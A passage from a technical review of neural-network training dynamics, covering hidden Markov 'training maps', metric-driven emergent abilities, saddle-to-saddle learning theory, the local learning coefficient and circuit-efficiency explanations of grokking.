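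Pohle and colleagues also tried the integrated completed likelihood, a criterion that favours states whose values hardly overlap. It selected two states in every data set with drifting averages. It would not help with the straight line, because slices of a line don't overlap, so it would also select eleven states there.

### What the objection weakens

The number of states is the least secure finding, as the even spacing of the later transitions in the smallest PolyPythias already suggested. Linear maps are also much weaker evidence of discrete states, because any group of runs that follows one smooth curve will produce one.

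One result from Elgaar and Amiri's small language models fits the straight line less well. The AIC and the BIC were both best at five states, whereas on the straight line the AIC would be best at 21 and the BIC at 11. This agreement suggests that the fit improved little beyond five states, so those runs probably had more structure than a steady drift. A smooth path with a few bends might be enough to explain the agreement.

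Slicing a single curve can't produce a fork, so the objection doesn't explain forks. For a map to fork, some runs must pass through combinations of statistics that others never reach, and many of the destabilised ResNet runs followed each edge of the fork. Two smooth curves that separate and rejoin would also produce a fork, so a fork doesn't prove that its vertices are regimes. Rescaling within each run can also produce one. If a fork remained when all runs were put on a common scale, it would be good evidence that the runs fall into distinct groups.

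There is some independent evidence that seeds can divide into distinct groups, though it concerns how runs end, not the path they take. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that the distribution of performance across seeds can have two separate peaks, with few seeds in between. They found this with continuous losses as well as with accuracy. Their tasks included grammatical generalisation and multiple-choice questions.

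Pohle and colleagues point out that the right number of states depends on what the model is for. Analysts use hidden Markov models to forecast share prices without believing that markets have a fixed number of states. Similarly, a training map can be a useful summary of 40 runs even if its states are slices of a continuous process. But that usefulness doesn't justify interpreting a state as a stage of learning.

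### Jumps that come from the way of scoring

A similar dispute concerns the size of language models. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in large ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the digits are independent. The probability that all L digits are right is:

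P(all correct) = pᴸ

For a five-digit answer, raising the accuracy on each digit, p, from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the share of correct answers from 3% to 17%. Raising p to 0.9 increases the share to 59%. Steady improvement on the digits can therefore seem sudden when measured by whole answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the right option is the model's first choice. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead, the jumps became steady improvement. They also deliberately produced jumps in small networks that compress and rebuild photographs. These networks got gradually better with size, but counting only the images with an error below some cutoff made the ability seem to appear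 suddenly. They conclude that some reported emergent abilities come from the choice of metric, but they don't rule out emergent abilities in general.

A state label works like one of these all-or-nothing metrics. The statistics behind it are continuous, but the label changes all at once when a run crosses a boundary. So a move from state 2 to state 3 is not by itself evidence that anything in the network changed quickly.

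The metric doesn't explain every jump, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer or with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The Brier score improved a little before the threshold, but no further than 0.75, the score for giving four options equal probability.

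The clearest counterexample concerns training time, which is more relevant to state graphs. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, an open language model. In one test, the prompt contains sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings appeared when they used a continuous measure, the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers. The pretraining loss and the scores on ordinary tests looked stable throughout.

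Jitter between updates doesn't fully explain these swings. One more training step barely changed the answers, even with a high learning rate, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity inside the network, and that recent training data determines which dominates.

This is good evidence for abrupt changes, but not for the kind of state in a training map. A checkpoint that generalised on one dataset often failed on another built to the same design, and the correlation between datasets was usually low (though higher in larger models). A map with a single state for the whole network couldn't represent these differences.

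A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes, as Kangaslahti and colleagues showed for the average loss. Even the straight line above could be the sum of a hundred evenly spaced, sudden changes. The eleven states would still be slices, and their boundaries would not match most of those changes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. It concludes that it is still not known which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in the network's mechanism.

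### Different measurements put the boundary in different places

Different ways of measuring a language model seem to put the boundaries between training stages in different places. If training had one set of natural stages, the boundaries should roughly agree. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked Pythia-1.4B across 19 checkpoints using its internal activity instead of its weights.

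At each layer, a model represents every token of a document as a list of numbers. Song and colleagues measured how far a document's average lies from those of other documents, relative to the spread of its own tokens, and how many directions the tokens spread in. On a plot of these two measures, the deeper layers of eight trained models all ended up in one small region, while the deeper layers of most networks with random weights drifted away from it.

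Between steps 256 and 512, the share of Pythia's deep-layer measurements inside this region rose from almost zero to the vast majority. The first boundary on the PolyPythias maps comes at step 2,000 or later on average. Judged by the weight statistics, a typical run is therefore still in its first state when the geometry changes most. The comparison is loose because the PolyPythias are all smaller than this Pythia model.

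How sharp the change looks also depends on what Song and colleagues measured. Being inside or outside a region is an all-or-nothing score, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies to it. But a continuous measure, the degree to which movement from one layer to the next continues in the same direction, also fell abruptly to about zero in the same interval. The rate at which neighbouring paths through the layers draw together rose from about zero without a clear jump, though Song and colleagues had to estimate it from groups of checkpoints, which could have blurred one. Steps 256 and 512 are also far apart that early in training, so even the first two changes may have been gradual over a couple of hundred steps.

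The boundary can also be invisible in the loss curve, the most common measurement of training. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare. Its output showed a distinct transition from word fragments to real words, but the loss curves did not show this transition.

Each of these boundaries may be real for the quantity measured, but a statement such as "training has five phases" is incomplete unless it names the measurement. Networks can also share a position and differ on another measurement. Song and colleagues found that the untrained Pythia, at step 0, happened to lie inside the region of trained models, yet its layer-to-layer movement was like that of the networks outside.

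### Tests that a slice would fail

Saving checkpoints more often is a simple way to tell regimes from slices. With ten times as many checkpoints of the same straight line, and negligible noise, the BIC would choose 32 states instead of 11, because each slice would contain enough observations to justify dividing it further. If a run really has five regimes, and little happens within each, the BIC should still choose five states.

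It would also help to include a model without states in the comparison. If the noise on the straight line has a standard deviation of 0.01, eleven states improve the log-likelihood by about 2,331 over a single state, while an ordinary straight-line fit improves it by about 3,363 with only one extra parameter. The line would clearly have the better BIC, but it can't be selected if every candidate is a hidden Markov model. For real training runs, the natural alternatives are a smooth curve for each statistic or a hidden Markov model whose averages can drift within a state. Any states that remained once drift was allowed would mark differences in how the network is changing, which is closer to what most people mean by a stage.

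*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar checks for any claim that an ability appears suddenly. These include using a continuous score, separating easy cases from hard ones, and looking for an internal measure that changes before the visible jump.

A stricter test, taken from physics, is whether the change between states gets sharper as the system grows. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and any finite system shows a softened version. No single network can therefore have a perfectly sharp boundary. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) treats grokking on modular addition as a candidate for this kind of transition, and also cites a rival account in which grokking is a slow relaxation like that of glass.

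The simplest control is to cut the path into equal pieces and check whether the fitted states do better. Guan did this for the Reddit and Yelp classifiers, testing each one on all the periods it was not trained on and comparing its scores on periods in the same state with its scores on periods in other states. The table shows the advantage of staying within a state in macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 averaged over classes.

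| Data | Number of pieces | Advantage within fitted states | Advantage within equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 11 | 0.1092 | 0.1041 |
| Yelp reviews | 15 | 0.0184 | 0.0167 |

The fitted states did better by about 5% for Reddit and 10% for Yelp. Both differences are statistically significant, but equal pieces gave over 90% of the advantage without using any information from the weights. Guan's explanation is that a few large shifts dominate each timeline, so almost any division into consecutive pieces will catch them.

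Guan's path follows years of changing data instead of training steps, so any regimes in it come from the data. In an ordinary training run, the mixture of data stays the same, and any regimes would have to come from the learning itself. The fitted states might therefore do better or worse against equal pieces there than they did on Guan's path.

The control also needs adapting for training maps. Cutting every run into six equal blocks of time would give all runs the same bag of states, which could not predict differences in convergence. A fairer control would divide the range of one statistic, such as the L2 norm, into six equal intervals. If time spent in those intervals predicted convergence as well as the six fitted states do for modular addition, the fitted boundaries would not improve the prediction.

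### Do checkpoints in the same state respond alike?

In a Markov model, the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next. Truong (2026) bases an experiment on this idea in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. Truong defines two checkpoints as sharing a state if they respond alike to the same disturbance when training continues afterward. The definition applies only to a particular disturbance and length of time.

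Truong used a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97 from half of the possible pairs. Truong applied a fixed rule to pick 114 checkpoints from 20 new runs, all from before test accuracy first reached 95%. Truong made two copies of each checkpoint and trained both on identical batches, but tripled the weight decay in one copy for the first 200 steps. The response was the difference between the copies' test losses, on a logarithmic scale, after 500 steps. Truong repeated this three times for each checkpoint, with new batches each time.

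The first question is whether a checkpoint has a characteristic response at all. If repeats from one checkpoint differed as much as different checkpoints do, there would be nothing to classify. Truong measured this with a ratio of variances, after removing consistent differences between runs:

ρ = variance between checkpoints / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats)

The result was 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.00945), or 0.934, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable responses. A checkpoint's response to this disturbance is therefore a stable property that researchers can measure. However, the ratio fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, mainly because the repeats drifted apart.

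Truong then looked for the same information in 15 measurements, or descriptors, of the checkpoint itself. Five described the singular values of the weight matrices, five the network's activity and outputs, and five the gradients and optimiser. Three familiar quantities (the weight norm, the training loss and the test loss) accounted for about 90% of the variation in a typical descriptor. Within a run, the remaining variation still helped predict how a checkpoint's response would differ from the run's average, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 on seeds left out of the fit.

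Matching checkpoints across runs was the harder task. For each checkpoint, Truong's procedure chose the most similar one from a run with a different seed and weight decay. Adding the 15 descriptors to the three familiar quantities reduced the difference between the matched checkpoints' responses by 16.1%. However, extra measurements can seem to help merely because they are correlated with the familiar ones.

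To check, Truong built 100 placebos. Each kept the part of every descriptor that the familiar quantities could predict and swapped the rest between seeds, which broke any real link to the response. The median improvement from the placebos was 12.9%, and 30 of them matched or beat the real descriptors' 16.1%. The real descriptors therefore did no better than expected from scrambled ones.

To check whether the test behind this negative result could have found a signal, Truong planted an artificial one in the descriptors. The test detected it reliably once it was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal measured in the real descriptors. A strong signal of this kind is therefore unlikely, but the test could have missed a weak one. The study covers only one task, one architecture and one disturbance, and the matching used only the responses at 500 steps. The matching also included runs that had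 helped to shape the analysis, whereas the repeatability result comes entirely from new runs.

Training maps depend on the comparison that failed here. They treat state 2 in one run as the same as state 2 in another, based on statistics much like Truong's first five descriptors. Rescaling within each run makes this harder to justify, because it places a checkpoint relative to the rest of its own run, and Truong's descriptors were informative in just that relative sense. But Truong did not test the states of a hidden Markov model, and broad groups of checkpoints might respond alike even if the closest individual matches don't. Applying the same pulse of weight decay to checkpoints with the same label, from many seeds, would show whether they respond alike in a given map.

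States defined by behaviour have passed a rougher version of the test. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3 checkpoints, one that generalised well on their small tests (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (at 4.9 trillion), and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attacks that start the model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer, compared with 21% for the later one. The later checkpoint had seen 400 billion more tokens, so a label based only on progress through training would have predicted the opposite. Wen and colleagues chose the pair for its contrast, but the earlier checkpoint also generalised better than several neighbouring checkpoints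 they tried.

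## Can the states be derived from theory instead of fitted?

A hidden Markov model finds states by grouping measurements, so its boundaries may not mean anything. A theory of training could reduce this doubt by predicting where runs slow down, and in what order, before anyone trains a network. The best-developed theory of this kind is saddle-to-saddle learning, in which a run lingers near one saddle, escapes in a direction that lowers the loss, and slows again near another saddle with lower loss. In a graph of this process, the vertices are the saddles and the minimum where training ends, and the edges are the escape routes.

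### Two modes in a linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved a simple case exactly. Their network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another, with nothing non-linear in between. The data contain several modes, each a pattern in the inputs that goes with a pattern in the outputs. A mode's target s is the strength of that relationship in the data, and a is the strength the network has learned so far. In suitable time units:

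da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a is the remaining error. The factor a appears because the network has two layers. Each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights, so neither can grow quickly while both are tiny. A single matrix would follow da/dt = s − a, which is fastest at the start and has no plateau. With two layers and a starting strength of a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

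a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

Suppose there are two modes, with targets 3 and 1, and both start at the same strength.

| Starting strength | Strong mode reaches half its target | Weak mode reaches half its target | Plateau between the two rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.000001 | 2.49 | 6.91 | 2.96 |
| 0.000000000001 | 4.79 | 13.82 | 7.56 |

The plateau here runs from the time the strong mode reaches 90% of its target to the time the weak mode reaches 10%. The jump from 10% to 90% takes 0.73 time units for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one, whatever the starting strength. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateaus without changing how long the jumps take. In the first row, the plateau is shorter than either jump, so the two jumps blur together. In the last row, it is more than three times as long as the slower jump. Training becomes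 an exact sequence of discrete states only in the limit as the initial weights shrink to zero.

The gradient is zero at four points, where each mode is either fully learned or not learned at all. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, it is 5 with neither mode learned, 4.5 with only the weak mode, 0.5 with only the strong mode and 0 with both. The point with both modes learned is the minimum, and the other three are saddles. A typical run starts near the saddle with neither mode, passes near the strong-mode saddle, and never comes near the weak-mode saddle. With ten modes of different strengths, there would be 1,024 such points, but a typical run would come near only 11 of them.

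Even here, the Markov assumption fails for the labels. With a starting strength of 0.000001, the weak mode has grown to about 0.00014 by the time the strong mode is half learned. This strength determines how long the next plateau lasts, but a label such as "strong mode learned" doesn't include it.

The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a very small learning rate, layers of equal strength and modes that start out independent. Saxe and colleagues tested it on 32 items whose features came from a branching tree. Linear networks that started with small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well. Networks with a tanh non-linearity did too, although they warn that this result probably depends on the problem.

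### Where forks could arise

In this linear network, the data determine the order of learning. In the second row of the table, the weak mode would have to start nearly 7,000 times larger to overtake the strong one. Random weights drawn on one scale would hardly ever produce that.

Closer targets make the order easier to reverse but don't produce a clean fork. With targets of 1.1 and 1, the weaker mode rises first if it starts only about three times larger, but the two modes then rise almost together, with no plateau in between. To finish half its rise two time units before the stronger mode, it must start about 180 times larger. The theory therefore predicts linear maps for nearly all runs of such networks.

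Zhang and colleagues extended this account to other architectures and found a second mechanism that gives the random seed more influence. They showed that a narrow network's solution is also a point of zero gradient in any wider network of the same type, for example when the extra units (hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) are switched off. This point is usually a saddle, because the extra units could still reduce the loss. They also showed that two units with equal weights keep them equal during training, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time. The number of units effectively in use then defines the state.

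The second mechanism appears when a unit's contribution depends on the square of its incoming weights. The simplest version is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a unit. If one unit starts at 0.0010 and another at 0.0009, the second is still below 0.009 when the first reaches 1. The first unit starts about 11% larger and ends up more than a hundred times larger. With exponential growth at equal rates, the gap would have stayed at about 11%.

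Zhang and colleagues tested the difference on linear networks and on linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer that belongs to the second kind.

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| All modes equally strong | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but don't disappear |

The simulations agreed with the theory in all four cases. This is a stronger test than matching a single loss curve, because the theory predicted that the two designs would respond differently to the same change.

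In the second kind of network, the seed determines which unit grows first. This doesn't create a fork by itself, because swapping two units leaves the function unchanged. A fork also requires the units to be biased towards different features, so that the first one to grow determines what the network learns next.

Networks with large random initial weights generally don't move from saddle to saddle, and the same is probably true of tanh networks. Zhang and colleagues analysed this movement only for two-layer networks, although their simulations of some deeper networks showed it too.

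### How long each step should take

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proposes a way to predict how long the plateaus last from the rule a network has to learn, for rules that depend on only a few of d inputs. If the inputs are bits written as +1 and −1, any such rule is a sum of products, such as z₁ + z₁z₂z₃.

The leap of a rule is the largest number of new inputs that the network has to find at once, with the products taken in the most convenient order. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the network can find z₁ first and then z₂ and z₃ together, so the leap is 2. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that learning a rule with leap L takes roughly this many steps:

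steps ≈ d^max(L − 1, 1)

This leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a negligible set of exceptional rules. The table applies it to three rules that use the same four inputs.

| Rule | Leap | Steps for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

The simpler products help the network learn the more complex ones. Once the network has learned z₁, the product z₁z₂ gives it a usable signal about z₂. Without the simpler products, the network has to align with all four inputs at once, and its gradient depends on them only weakly.

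Abbe and colleagues simulated a network with 100 inputs and 300 hidden neurons learning a rule whose products contain 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The network found the inputs in four groups, of 1, 4, 4 and 5, with a plateau before each drop in the loss. The proof is narrower than the conjecture, applying only to certain rules on Gaussian inputs, and to two-layer networks trained one layer at a time with limits on the weights.

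A rule such as z₁z₂z₃ + z₄z₅z₆ would be a good one to test for a fork, since both products require a leap of three and learning one doesn't help with learning the other. Networks trained from different seeds might learn the products in different orders, or they might learn both at about the same time.

The theory also assumes a fresh example at every step, so the network has nothing to memorise. A sparse parity of three bits is a single product with a leap of three, so the theory predicts one plateau followed by one drop. The hidden progress described by Barak and colleagues takes place during that plateau. The training map for sparse parity has more states and a fork, but those runs reused a fixed set of examples. The extra states may come from memorisation and weight decay, which the leap does not measure.

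### Predicting which feature comes next

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned saddle-to-saddle learning into a procedure that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in loss. Every hidden neuron starts out dormant, with weights close to zero. The procedure then alternates between two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output best matches the remaining error. Its size grows much more slowly than its direction changes. The first neuron to reach a set size becomes active.
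2. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new remaining error for the dormant neurons to match.

The procedure gives the saddles in order, and the time training spends near each. It is an approximation, and Kunin and colleagues proved that it becomes exact only for one very simple type of network, again as the initial weights approach zero.

They applied the theory to modular addition, using a two-layer network whose neurons square their input. In one experiment with modulus 20, the pattern representing each number contained three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the network learns the waves from strongest to weakest, with the loss falling from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero. The simulation closely matched the predicted order and timing. Other things being equal, a wave half as strong should take about eight times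 as long to learn, because the predicted wait is inversely proportional to the cube of the strength.

When plain symbols represent the numbers, as in most experiments on this task, all the waves are equally strong. The data then don't favor any frequency, so the random initial weights determine which ones the network learns, in line with what He and colleagues found. Runs with different seeds could therefore take many different routes through the frequencies, but a training map can't tell frequencies apart and would miss nearly all of these routes.

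This theory can't explain grokking as it stands. Kunin and colleagues trained on all 400 pairs, so the network had no unseen problems on which to improve late. They also acknowledge that loss curves in practice don't always have visible steps.

For deep networks, theory has so far mainly described the first step. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied how networks with small initial weights leave the saddle at zero. Along the best escape direction, a single pattern dominates each deeper layer. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which means at least twice as large in the sixteenth layer. They suggest that such networks go on to visit further saddles, but have not proved it.

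### Measuring the room around a solution

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, starts from the fact that many different weights can give a neural network the same function. Some solutions therefore have much more room around them than others. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a measure of this room for a single solution. Take a minimum of the loss and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of it. For small ε, apart from a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears:

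V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For the two-weight loss w₁² + w₂², the good region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1 and halving the tolerance halves the area. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ = 1/4, and halving the tolerance leaves 84% of the area. A lower coefficient means a larger good region at small tolerances, and such a solution counts as simpler in the theory.

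The coefficient has an advantage over the statistics behind a training map in that it stays the same when the weights are smoothly and reversibly reparameterized. For example, rescaling a layer without affecting the network's output changes the layer's norm but, in theory, not the coefficient.

To predict states, the theory compares regions of weight space by a score that combines loss and complexity:

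F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the loss, and a lower score is better. With few examples, a simple region can have a better score than a more complex one despite its higher loss. With many, the loss term dominates and the more complex region has the better score. This switch is a phase transition in a precise sense, but it happens as the amount of data grows, and for a Bayesian learner, which considers all possible weights in proportion to their probability. Ordinary training follows one set of weights through time on a fixed amount of data.

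### Polygons as states

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two kinds of transition are related. Their network compresses six features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the features from them. The weights for each feature form an arrow in a plane, and the arrow tips often form a regular polygon. Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss is zero at many of these polygons and calculated the coefficient for some of them.

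| Configuration | Coefficient λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with one feature left out | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the missing feature | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

For the Bayesian learner, the theory predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. Sampling showed that the switch happened between 600 and 700 examples.

Ordinary training also paused at these configurations. One run moved from one variant of a square to another, then to the pentagon, then to the pentagon with a constant guess. Each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated coefficient. This is close to a training map derived from theory, because each configuration has a known shape, loss and complexity.

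The edges are less certain than the vertices. Training and the Bayesian learner share vertices, but Chen and colleagues never saw training go from the pentagon to the hexagon, as the Bayesian learner does. They propose that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but not necessarily the reverse. Their analysis was inconclusive for two of the transitions they observed.

They also chose the starting points to make transitions easy to see. One set of runs began at a square with a little noise added, and another began at 400 points sampled from the Bayesian learner. The experiments therefore don't show how often networks that start from ordinary random weights would take each path.

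### Estimating the coefficient in larger networks

Exact coefficients are known for only a few kinds of model. For the rest, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by checking how much the loss rises when the weights move a little:

λ̂ = (n / ln n) × (average loss of nearby weights − loss at the checkpoint)

With 10,000 examples and an average rise in loss of 0.05, the estimate is about 54. The method finds the nearby weights by taking many small, noisy gradient steps, while a spring-like term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. Unlike the restricted loss for modular addition, the method requires no knowledge of the task.

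The estimates matched the exact values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues also applied the method to a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and better test accuracy. No exact values exist for that network, so only comparisons between its runs are meaningful.

In a revised version of their paper, Lau and colleagues cite Hoogland and colleagues (2024), who used the estimate to detect transitions as small transformers acquired in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in a prompt. ICLR Blogposts recommends the same study for its use of principal component analysis on losses. These stages are less purely theoretical than the polygons, because researchers use the theory to choose what to measure but still have to find the transitions in the measurements, much as they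 do with weight statistics.

One of the estimator's weaknesses is that it depends on the sampler's settings. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune them to keep the calculation stable. Across its four experiments, the step size ranged from 0.0005 to 0.003, the spring strength was 1 or 5, and the number of steps ranged from 400 to 2,000.

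A more basic problem is that the definition requires the weights to be at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints aren't. Near a saddle, some nearby weights have a lower loss than the checkpoint, which can push the estimate below zero. Chen and colleagues got negative values for some configurations, and a true coefficient can't be negative.

They reply that the estimates were still in the correct order, with higher values for the less degenerate configurations. Lau and colleagues likewise recommend comparing relative values with everything else held fixed, and point to the accurate results for linear networks. These defences are reasonable for comparing similar finished networks but weaker for following a single run, since one set of sampler settings may suit some parts of training better than others. Anyone using a change in the estimate as a state boundary should check that the change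 still appears under different settings.

### Comparing fitted and derived states

Hu et al. and ICLR Blogposts compared their fitted states with loss curves, not with derived states. Kunin et al. and Chen et al. checked derived states against simulated training but did not fit a hidden Markov model. Comparing fitted and derived states directly would require labeling the same training runs with both.

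The two-mode linear network would be the easiest place to start, because the theory predicts exactly three states for a typical run. Researchers could train it from 40 seeds, fit a hidden Markov model to the usual 14 statistics, and compare the fitted state boundaries with the predicted ones. With very small initial weights, the fit would very likely capture both jumps, but it might well split each jump into several extra states, as it would split a straight line. Repeating the fit with larger initial weights would show whether it still produces sharp states after the plateaus have blurred together.

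No theory yet predicts the detour states on the modular addition map, so they need a different check. If state 5 lies near a saddle, its checkpoints should have a very small gradient and at least one direction in which the loss curves downwards. Ersoy and colleagues found such a direction on MNIST, though they did so by varying the weight penalty. Finding one in state 5 would give a reason for the delay, because a run that passes an extra saddle has an extra plateau to cross.

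## What can a path through states explain about generalisation?

A saddle in state 5 would explain why four of the modular addition runs were slow, but not why all 40 runs eventually learned to add pairs they had never trained on. Generalisation raises four questions: whether a run generalises, when it does, which rule it adopts, and why that rule works on new data.

A path through states is most useful for explaining when a network generalises, since some boundaries on the modular addition map fall close to convergence. Even this timing depends on the convention used to define it, because runs on modular addition can drop back below the threshold long after grokking, as Truong found and as happened with running parity. The modular addition map can't help explain whether a run generalises, because every run converged and there are no failed runs to compare. Explanations that don't begin with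 states help show what the other questions require.

### Why a general solution can be cheaper

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, ask why a network that already gets every training example right would switch to a different solution. They suppose the network has two circuits, one that memorises the examples and one that computes the general rule. The prediction loss keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises further above the others, which favours larger weights. Weight decay, which acts here as a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, favours smaller ones.

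A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorised solution, even though training accuracy can't improve.

Grokking also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two lookup tables in place of the circuits. Generalisation was delayed when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn. The test loss never fell when the general table was less efficient, and there was no delay when the two tables learned at the same speed. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking in a model built for the purpose, but it doesn't show that real networks meet them.

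The account also predicts a critical amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a general one already gets new examples right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs 0.4 units of squared norm per example and the general rule needs 800 units in total. Memorising then needs less norm than the general rule below 2,000 examples and more above it. Changing the strength of weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so the critical amount should stay the same.

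### Taking the data away again

Varma and colleagues measured separately the norm a network needs to memorise and the norm it needs to generalise. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on large sets of correct sums, checking that over 95% of the output of this second group came from the waves used for addition. For a given score, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the data grew, but the networks trained on correct sums did not. Results varied a good deal between random seeds, possibly because some choices of frequency are more efficient than others.

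A more surprising prediction is that a network should lose the rule if it continues training on too little of its original data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on every sum modulo 113, then continued training on only part of the set. When that part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay almost overlapped, as predicted. This is strong evidence because the smaller set contained no new examples that could have overwritten the rule.

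They also looked for runs near the critical size that settled on a mixture of the two circuits, which the theory allows but doesn't require. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

The six-state map could not have shown any of this, because all 40 of its runs used 3,831 pairs. It can only relate differences between runs to their seeds, so it can't show that with 1,000 pairs there might be no generalising state to reach. Researchers would have to fit one model, on a common scale, to runs with different amounts of data and check whether the runs that fail to generalise follow a different path through the states.

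### How firm is the critical size?

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a network has too little data to generalise or has not trained for long enough. *When Data Falls Short* puts the critical data size for modular addition at about 25% of the pairs, based on runs of up to 30,000 epochs. The runs with 1,500 to 2,050 pairs used only 12% to 16% of all pairs, but some generalised completely after much longer training.

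*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* estimates how the time to grok depends on the set-up:

steps to grok ∝ width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04) × learning rate^(−0.50) × weight decay^(−0.64)

Doubling the data cuts the waiting time by about 75%, while doubling the width cuts it by 17%. The formula can't hold for very small datasets, because it gives a finite waiting time even when there is too little data for a network to generalise at all. The paper also reports that networks never generalise when weight decay is below about 1.0. But it counted any run that took more than 150,000 steps as a failure, so some of those networks might have generalised with more training. More data doesn't always help, either. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites parity experiments in which networks generalised from smaller datasets but failed to learn a larger one in the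 time allowed.

The most serious gap in the efficiency account is its reliance on weight decay, since networks can grok without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. *When Data Falls Short* strengthens the objection with an experiment on networks trained on 20% of the sums modulo 107. Networks guided by the output probabilities of another network, which had already learned addition modulo 113, generalised even without weight decay, whereas unguided networks failed. However, the guidance adds information that the correct answers don't provide. The result therefore shows that the critical size depends on the training signal, but it doesn't show that efficiency is irrelevant.

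Efficiency also concerns which circuit should dominate in the end, and doesn't predict how large a network must be before a delay appears. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat this as a race. They measured how long small transformers took to learn modular division and how long they took to memorise an equal amount of random data. The memorisation times fitted this formula:

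epochs to memorise ≈ 12.1 × exp(11.1f)

The fraction f is the information in the dataset divided by the network's capacity, estimated at 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, a network with 200,000 parameters trained on half the pairs would need about 260 epochs to memorise them, and one with a million would need about 22. The smaller network may therefore find the general rule before it memorises the pairs, and so show no delay, even though it has room to memorise them all.

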